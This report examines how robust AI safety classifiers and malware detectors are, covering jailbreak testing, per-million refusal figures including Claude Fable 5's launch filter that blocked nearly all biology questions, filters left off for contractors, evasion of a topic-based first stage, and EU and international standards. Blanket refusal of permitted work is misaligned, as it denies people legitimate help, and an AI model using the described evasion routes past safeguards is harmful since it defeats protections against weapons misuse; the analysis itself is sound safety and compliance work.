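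The choice of testers may matter more than the number of hours they spend testing. Commenting on Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, thezvi notes that the UK's AI Security Institute seems much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other sources.

### Refusals per million harmless requests

A small percentage can still affect many people. If almost all ordinary traffic is harmless, the published rates convert as follows:

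| Version | Rate | Refusals per million harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 prototype | 44% | 440,000 |
| Improved 2025 version, same range of weapons | 1.74% | 17,400 |
| Improved 2025 version, chemical weapons only | 0.38% extra | 3,800 extra |
| Final 2026 design | 0.05% | at most about 500 |

The figure of 3,800 per million comes from a sample of 5,000 conversations, and 0.38% of that is only 19. Anthropic says the increase was not statistically significant. A sample that is consistent with no increase is usually also consistent with twice the estimated increase, which would be 7,600 per million.

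The figure of 500 is firmer because it comes from a month of real traffic, which the classifiers scored without blocking anything. It is an upper estimate because the 0.05% includes every flagged query, and some of those may have been harmful, though Anthropic's post describes them all as harmless.

The same post calls the change from 0.38% to 0.05% an 87% drop. The two figures come from different traffic and different rules, and one counts conversations while the other counts queries. In Cunningham and colleagues' comparison, the older pair of classifiers flagged 0.073% of traffic, so the final design reduced refusals by about a third. The first cascade flagged even less traffic, 0.036%.

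These averages also don't show which users get refused. Sharma and colleagues found a more noticeable increase in refusals for questions about chemistry, and Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the other classifiers did. A chemist could therefore be refused every day by a filter that most users never notice.

Claude Fable 5 shows how large this effect can become. According to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked because it considered a missed dangerous request much worse than a false alarm. When the classifier flagged a question, a less capable model answered instead, so users were inconvenienced but usually still got a reply.

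Anthropic then rewrote the rules to describe harmless uses in more detail, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. In its tests, this cut the number of biology questions sent to the weaker model by about 85%. Anthropic's post doesn't include the starting rate, so readers can't convert the improvement into refusals per million. Anthropic reports that the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful requests, but doesn't give the share caught before and after the change, so the fall in false positives is hard to judge. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model.

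### Comparing another developer's filter

OpenAI also uses two stages. Cunningham and colleagues quote its description of the first as a fast classifier that determines whether the content is related to biology. If it is, a second classifier that uses more compute examines the conversation. Anthropic's first stage looks for signs of a harmful exchange instead, so it can let an ordinary biology question through without a second check. OpenAI's first stage has a simpler task, but an attacker who hides the topic could avoid the second stage.

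This comparison covers only the designs. Two companies' blocking rates would be comparable only if both had used the same questions, marked answers the same way and refused a similar share of harmless requests. The prototype's 44% refusal rate shows how misleading a comparison could be if refusal rates differed.

### How far the claim holds

The results support the claim that the filters block most known attacks and make a broad new one hard to find, but not the stronger claim that an attacker cannot steer them. Outsiders found universal jailbreaks for the 2025 public version and for the first 2026 cascade. The one high-risk method against the final design took about 30 hours to find, by someone who had been told the design in advance and offered payment.

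That claim applies to only one version of the filter. After an outside report in 2026 of a way past Fable 5's cybersecurity filter, Anthropic (2026) trained a new classifier to block the reported behaviour. Retraining can close one gap and open another, so hours of testing on the old weights are weaker evidence about the new version.

The human tests also used fixed questions in a chat window. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that these tests don't show how well the classifiers would work in other settings, such as when a model carries out long tasks with software tools.

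Neither paper reports a test of forced false alarms. The refusal rates come from ordinary traffic, in which nobody was trying to get someone else's request blocked. Language models often process material written by outsiders, such as web pages and emails. Someone could try to word a page so that the filter stops any reply that summarises it, just as the rival shop tried to get the newsletter blocked. This would violate prediction integrity under the NIST definition, and a refusal rate of 0.05% on ordinary traffic is not evidence that the filter can resist it.

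Tests of the classifier can't show whether it is running. Sharma and colleagues investigated one apparent universal jailbreak and found that the system had continued sending up to 128 tokens after the classifier flagged the reply. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports a much larger failure. From May 2025 to April 2026, a setting meant for internal use switched off the filters for about 50,000 contractors, along with the logging that would have revealed the problem.

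Anthropic later had a language model search the 133 million exchanges for dangerous biological content. It marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate testing. This is somewhat reassuring about what the contractors did, although the search was itself a classifier and could have missed harmful exchanges. The filter was off for this traffic during those eleven months, so its false negative rate was 100%, regardless of how robust it was when switched on.

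## Meeting laws and standards and documenting the evidence

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, requires some classifiers to resist evasion. Under Article 15(5), AI systems that the law classes as high-risk must be resilient against outsiders who try to change their use, outputs or performance by exploiting their weaknesses.

The article requires systems to include measures, "where appropriate", against named attacks, including data poisoning, model poisoning, and inputs designed to make the model err, which it calls adversarial examples or model evasion. The measures must suit the circumstances and the risks. The article gives no error rate, attack budget or test method, so a provider (the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name) can't tell from the law alone how much resistance is enough.

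### Which classifiers the law covers, and when

High-risk systems fall into two groups. A stand-alone system is high-risk if the law lists its use in Annex III, as it does for classifiers that sort job applications. An applicant who hides flattering keywords in a CV to fool such a classifier is attempting evasion. A system embedded in a product is high-risk if it affects safety and the product, such as a medical device, already needs an outside safety assessment under EU law.

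Many security classifiers fall outside the AI Act's high-risk categories. The Act's list of high-risk uses doesn't include spam filters. It includes remote biometric identification, which can pick a person out of a crowd, but not systems that only check whether people are who they claim to be. Under a recital, components used solely for cybersecurity aren't safety components of critical infrastructure, so a malware detector usually isn't high-risk either. Its owner may still need evidence similar to what the Act requires because a customer or insurer asks for it.

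The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the requirements from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products. The change took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, six days before the first original deadline. The Parliament and Council said they delayed the requirements partly because technical standards were late.

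The requirements apply to a recruitment classifier sold before 2 December 2027 only if its design changes significantly after that date. The law's wording is unclear on whether routine retraining counts as such a change. Older systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has banned AI systems that foreseeably and reproducibly generate child sexual abuse material, or intimate images of real people without their consent, unless the provider has reasonable safeguards. The recitals mention content classifiers as one possible safeguard. The safeguards must match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" such output, even when users try to get around them in foreseeable ways. The provider of an image generator therefore needs evidence that its filter resists evasion, although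 "sufficiently" sets no numerical threshold.

### The draft European standard

In May 2026, the European standards bodies CEN/CENELEC released prEN 18282, a draft standard they wrote to support Article 15(5). The full text costs at least €149.80 from DIN, the German standards body. The free sample includes the contents list, the scope and many of the definitions, which show what the draft covers but not how strict its requirements are.

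The draft defines model evasion as an attack in which someone can "alter correct behaviour of an AI system on specific input or classes of inputs". This covers both forced false alarms and missed threats, since each replaces a correct answer with a wrong one. The definition doesn't require the attacker to alter an input, so a planted backdoor or a flipped bit in the model's memory would also fit it.

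Its definition of an adversarial example is too narrow in a different way, because it requires a "small perturbation" of a normal input. Malware with 100 added pieces of harmless code has changed a lot, so a tester who followed this definition literally could leave it out. The scope covers any input designed to make the model err, so it is a better basis for an allowed set.

The draft treats data poisoning, model poisoning and model evasion separately. For each one, it groups measures under the five verbs in Article 15(5): prevent, detect, respond, resolve and control. The sample defines "detect" as identifying attacks or attempts, and "control" as limiting their consequences over time. The specific measures are in the paid text, but an app shop that screens for malware might do the following:

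| Heading | Possible measure against evasion |
|---|---|
| Prevent | Train the detector on altered malware, or use a monotone classifier |
| Detect | Look for accounts that submit many near-copies of one app |
| Respond | Suspend the account and have an analyst check its apps |
| Resolve | Add the evasive apps to the training data, retrain and test again |
| Control | Restrict what any new app can do during its first month |

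The last measure limits the damage from attacks that nobody has noticed, which matters because the other measures may not stop every attack. One of the draft's principles is that "It is not possible to eliminate all cybersecurity risks." Another lets a provider use alternative measures if a technique isn't reasonably attainable, as long as the technical documentation justifies the choice.

The draft also has separate clauses on poisoning tests and adversarial tests. The adversarial testing clause covers which attacks are relevant, how to design and run the tests, and what to assume about the attacker's knowledge. Other clauses cover red-team testing, the events that call for new tests, and acceptance criteria. These headings match the main decisions in a sound evaluation, but the free sample doesn't show whether the acceptance criteria contain any numbers.

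### Where the draft stands

The CEN/CENELEC draft reached public enquiry on 7 May 2026, over eight months late, according to a catalogue entry. In Germany, the enquiry ran until 15 July. The same entry, from mid-2026, gives 12 January 2027 as the planned publication date.

After an enquiry, a draft standard normally goes to a formal vote. CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided to let some AI standards skip this vote if the enquiry result is positive, and to hold comments from the enquiry for the next version. If prEN 18282 skips the vote, its definition of an adversarial example could stay unchanged in the first edition, regardless of the comments. It may still go to a vote, as a related CEN/CENELEC standard on quality management did, in a vote that closed in June 2026.

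After the standard is published, the European Commission must cite it in the EU's Official Journal. Only then will authorities presume that a system built to the standard meets the legal requirements it covers. A provider with a deadline of 2 December 2027 would have less than eleven months to use the standard, even if it appears on time and is cited immediately. Waiting for the final text before starting tests would therefore be risky, especially since the attacks and the allowed set depend more on the classifier than on the standard.

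### Three other documents

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223, 2025), a European standard that is free to download, requires developers and operators to ensure that AI systems can "withstand adversarial AI attacks". It doesn't specify which attacks. If the requirement is read literally, the toy spam filter fails because three office words defeat it, and every image classifier on RobustBench fails too. Elsewhere, the standard acknowledges that some risk will remain whatever controls an owner applies.

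Its other provisions are easier to check. Developers must test a system before release, operators must test it before deployment, and both should use independent testers. Developers must tell operators about threats they can't fix, and operators must tell users. The standard recommends new security tests after a major update. It doesn't use the word "evasion". Its examples of attacks to include in a threat model are data poisoning and two attacks on privacy, so an owner who copied them would leave out detection-time attacks.

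National standards bodies had to adopt EN 304 223 by 30 September 2026, but adoption doesn't make it law. EVS (2025), the Estonian standards body, lists no EU directive or regulation for it.

ISO/IEC 27090, *Cybersecurity — Artificial intelligence (AI) — Addressing security threats and compromises to AI systems* (2026), is the newest of the three. The Serbian standards body's catalogue lists its publication date as 14 October 2026. According to IsecT's *ISO/IEC 27090* (2026), an independent web page about the standard, it gives about a page of advice on each of at least a dozen threats, including evasion. The web page describes evasion as misleading a system with crafted "training or prompt inputs". Crafted training inputs would normally count as poisoning, so a claim that refers to this standard should still include its own definition of evasion.

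NIST's 2025 taxonomy covers evasion in the most technical detail, with separate parts on white-box attacks, black-box attacks and defences. Vassilev and colleagues state that it is voluntary, creates no legal requirement and provides no legal defence. They don't recommend an acceptable level of risk, because that depends on the use. NIST has reported an error on the page where the taxonomy's index of attack types begins, so anyone who cites an attack by its index number should check for a correction.

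| Document | Legal force | Numerical pass mark | Evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15(5) | Binding for high-risk systems from the dates above | None | Requires measures where appropriate |
| CEN/CENELEC draft | None yet | None in the free sample | Separate clauses on measures and testing |
| ETSI standard | Voluntary | None | Systems must withstand adversarial attacks |
| ISO/IEC standard | Guidance | None in ISO's summary | Describes the threat, how to detect it and how to reduce it |
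| Vassilev and colleagues | Voluntary | None | Describes attacks, defences and their limits |

An owner can use the NIST taxonomy to choose attacks and the ETSI standard to organise the work around them. Evidence that a classifier resists evasion has to come from tests of that classifier, not from a statement that it follows either document.

### A sample evidence file

Suppose an app store uses a classifier to check Android apps before listing them. The table shows what the store's evidence file might contain. All figures and limits are invented.

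| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Classifier | Version 7, threshold 0.80, with fingerprints of the weights and the program that extracts the features |
| Attackers' goals | A malware author wants an app listed. A rival who supplies a free code library wants the shop to block harmless apps that use it |
| Attackers' knowledge | All weights and the threshold |
| Allowed set for the malware author | Add up to 100 code fragments from harmless apps. The malware must still install and pass tests of its harmful behaviour |
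| Allowed set for the rival | Add up to 20 code fragments to the library. Apps that use it must still work and be harmless |
| Pass marks, set before testing | At least 50% robust detection, at most 1% false positives on unaltered apps, and at most 5% of apps flagged after the rival's changes |
| False positive rate | 100 of 20,000 unaltered harmless apps, or 0.5%: pass |
| Worst result for the malware author's attacks | 1,100 of 2,000 malicious apps still flagged, or 55%: pass |
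| Worst result for the rival's attacks | 80 of 1,000 harmless apps flagged, or 8%: fail |
| Remaining risk | 45% of the test malware can get through. The rival can get some harmless apps blocked. The classifier never sees code that an app downloads after installation |
| Retest | After any of the events listed below, or after six months |

The figure of 55% comes from three attacks on the same 2,000 malicious apps:

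| Attack | Apps still flagged |
|---|---|
| None | 1,860 |
| Transfer from three substitute classifiers | 1,520 |
| Greedy search using the real weights | 1,240 |
| Learned search using the real weights | 1,180 |
| Worst of the three for each app | 1,100 |

The last row counts only apps that stayed flagged under all three attacks. An owner who tested only the strongest attack would have reported 59%. The sampling error is about 2 percentage points either way, so the result is safely above the pass mark of 50%, whereas a result of 51% would not have been.

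A classifier that misses 45% of altered malware may still be good enough to pass. That test assumed the attacker had the weights, and the transfer attack suggests that an attacker without them would get 24% of the malware through. The shop also has other checks. The file should explain this reasoning next to the pass mark, so that readers who disagree can see which part they dispute.

Because the test failed, the shop can't claim prediction integrity against the rival. It could narrow the claim to malware authors, or change the classifier and run all the tests again. It could also have an analyst review each app before blocking it, but then it would need to show that analysts correct most of the forced false alarms and can keep up with the number of apps.

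The file should come with the attack code and its settings, the random seeds, the testers' names and employer, and the altered apps that the classifier missed. With those apps, a second tester can confirm the failures in minutes without repeating the search. The CEN/CENELEC draft also lists instructions for use among its documentation headings. These instructions might warn operators that raising the threshold invalidates the detection figures, because the classifier would then flag fewer altered apps.

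The ETSI standard recommends describing unresolved threats in detail, but publishing the code fragments that defeat the classifier would help malware authors. The shop could publish the size and nature of the remaining risk, and give the fragments only to operators and testers who need them.

These events should trigger a retest:

- The owner retrains the classifier, or changes the threshold, the features or any step before the classifier.
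- Someone publishes a stronger attack that works within the allowed set.
- A real attacker uses an edit that the allowed set leaves out.
- The fingerprint of the running model no longer matches the one in the file.

The first item goes further than the ETSI standard, which recommends new tests only after major updates. Small updates can matter too. McFadden and colleagues found that monthly updates made hardened detectors much easier to evade unless the updates included newly altered apps. An owner who retrains monthly could run the strongest attack on a few hundred apps each time and repeat the whole test every six months. The test has a six-month limit because apps change even if the classifier does not.

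### Should there be a fixed pass mark?

None of the published requirements includes a number, which some people will see as a serious gap. If the law set a minimum, such as 80% robust detection with at most 1% false positives, buyers could compare products and authorities could reject weak ones without arguing about the word "appropriate". Providers would also know in advance what they had to achieve. Without a minimum, a provider can run the tests first and then decide the result is good enough.

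One objection is that different uses need different balances. Vassilev, who led the NIST taxonomy, argues in a presentation that nobody can maximise both accuracy and adversarial robustness, so organisations have to set priorities for each use. A shop that can send doubtful apps to an analyst can accept more false positives than a system that deletes files automatically, so a single limit would be too strict for one or too lax for the other.

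A more serious problem is that the measured result depends on how hard the tester tries to break the model. Suppose the law required 50% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a limit of 8/255, measured with AutoAttack. One version of the dummy-class defence would pass, and Mądry and colleagues' 2018 model would fail. Yet a better attack brings the dummy-class defence far below 50%, and the 2018 model is probably more robust. A provider that needed to pass would also have a good reason not to look for the better attack.

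The choice of allowed set can make an even larger difference. McFadden and colleagues' hardened detectors stopped most attacks that used code fragments seen in training, but few attacks that could also use other fragments. A law that fixed the percentage but let providers choose the fragments would achieve very little.

Pass marks also go out of date. A minimum based on the best CIFAR-10 result in 2018 would now be easy to meet.

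These objections rule out a single mark for all classifiers. A regulator could still set one for a narrow use in which every provider faces much the same attackers, such as checking selfies against identity documents. The regulator would also have to fix the allowed set and the highest acceptable false positive rate, use testers who are rewarded for finding failures, and revise the mark regularly.

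For other uses, the law or a standard could require owners to choose their own pass marks, explain them and record them with a date before testing begins. An owner could still choose an easy mark, but couldn't change it later. If the app shop had waited for its results, it could have set the limit for the rival's attacks at 10% and reported a pass.
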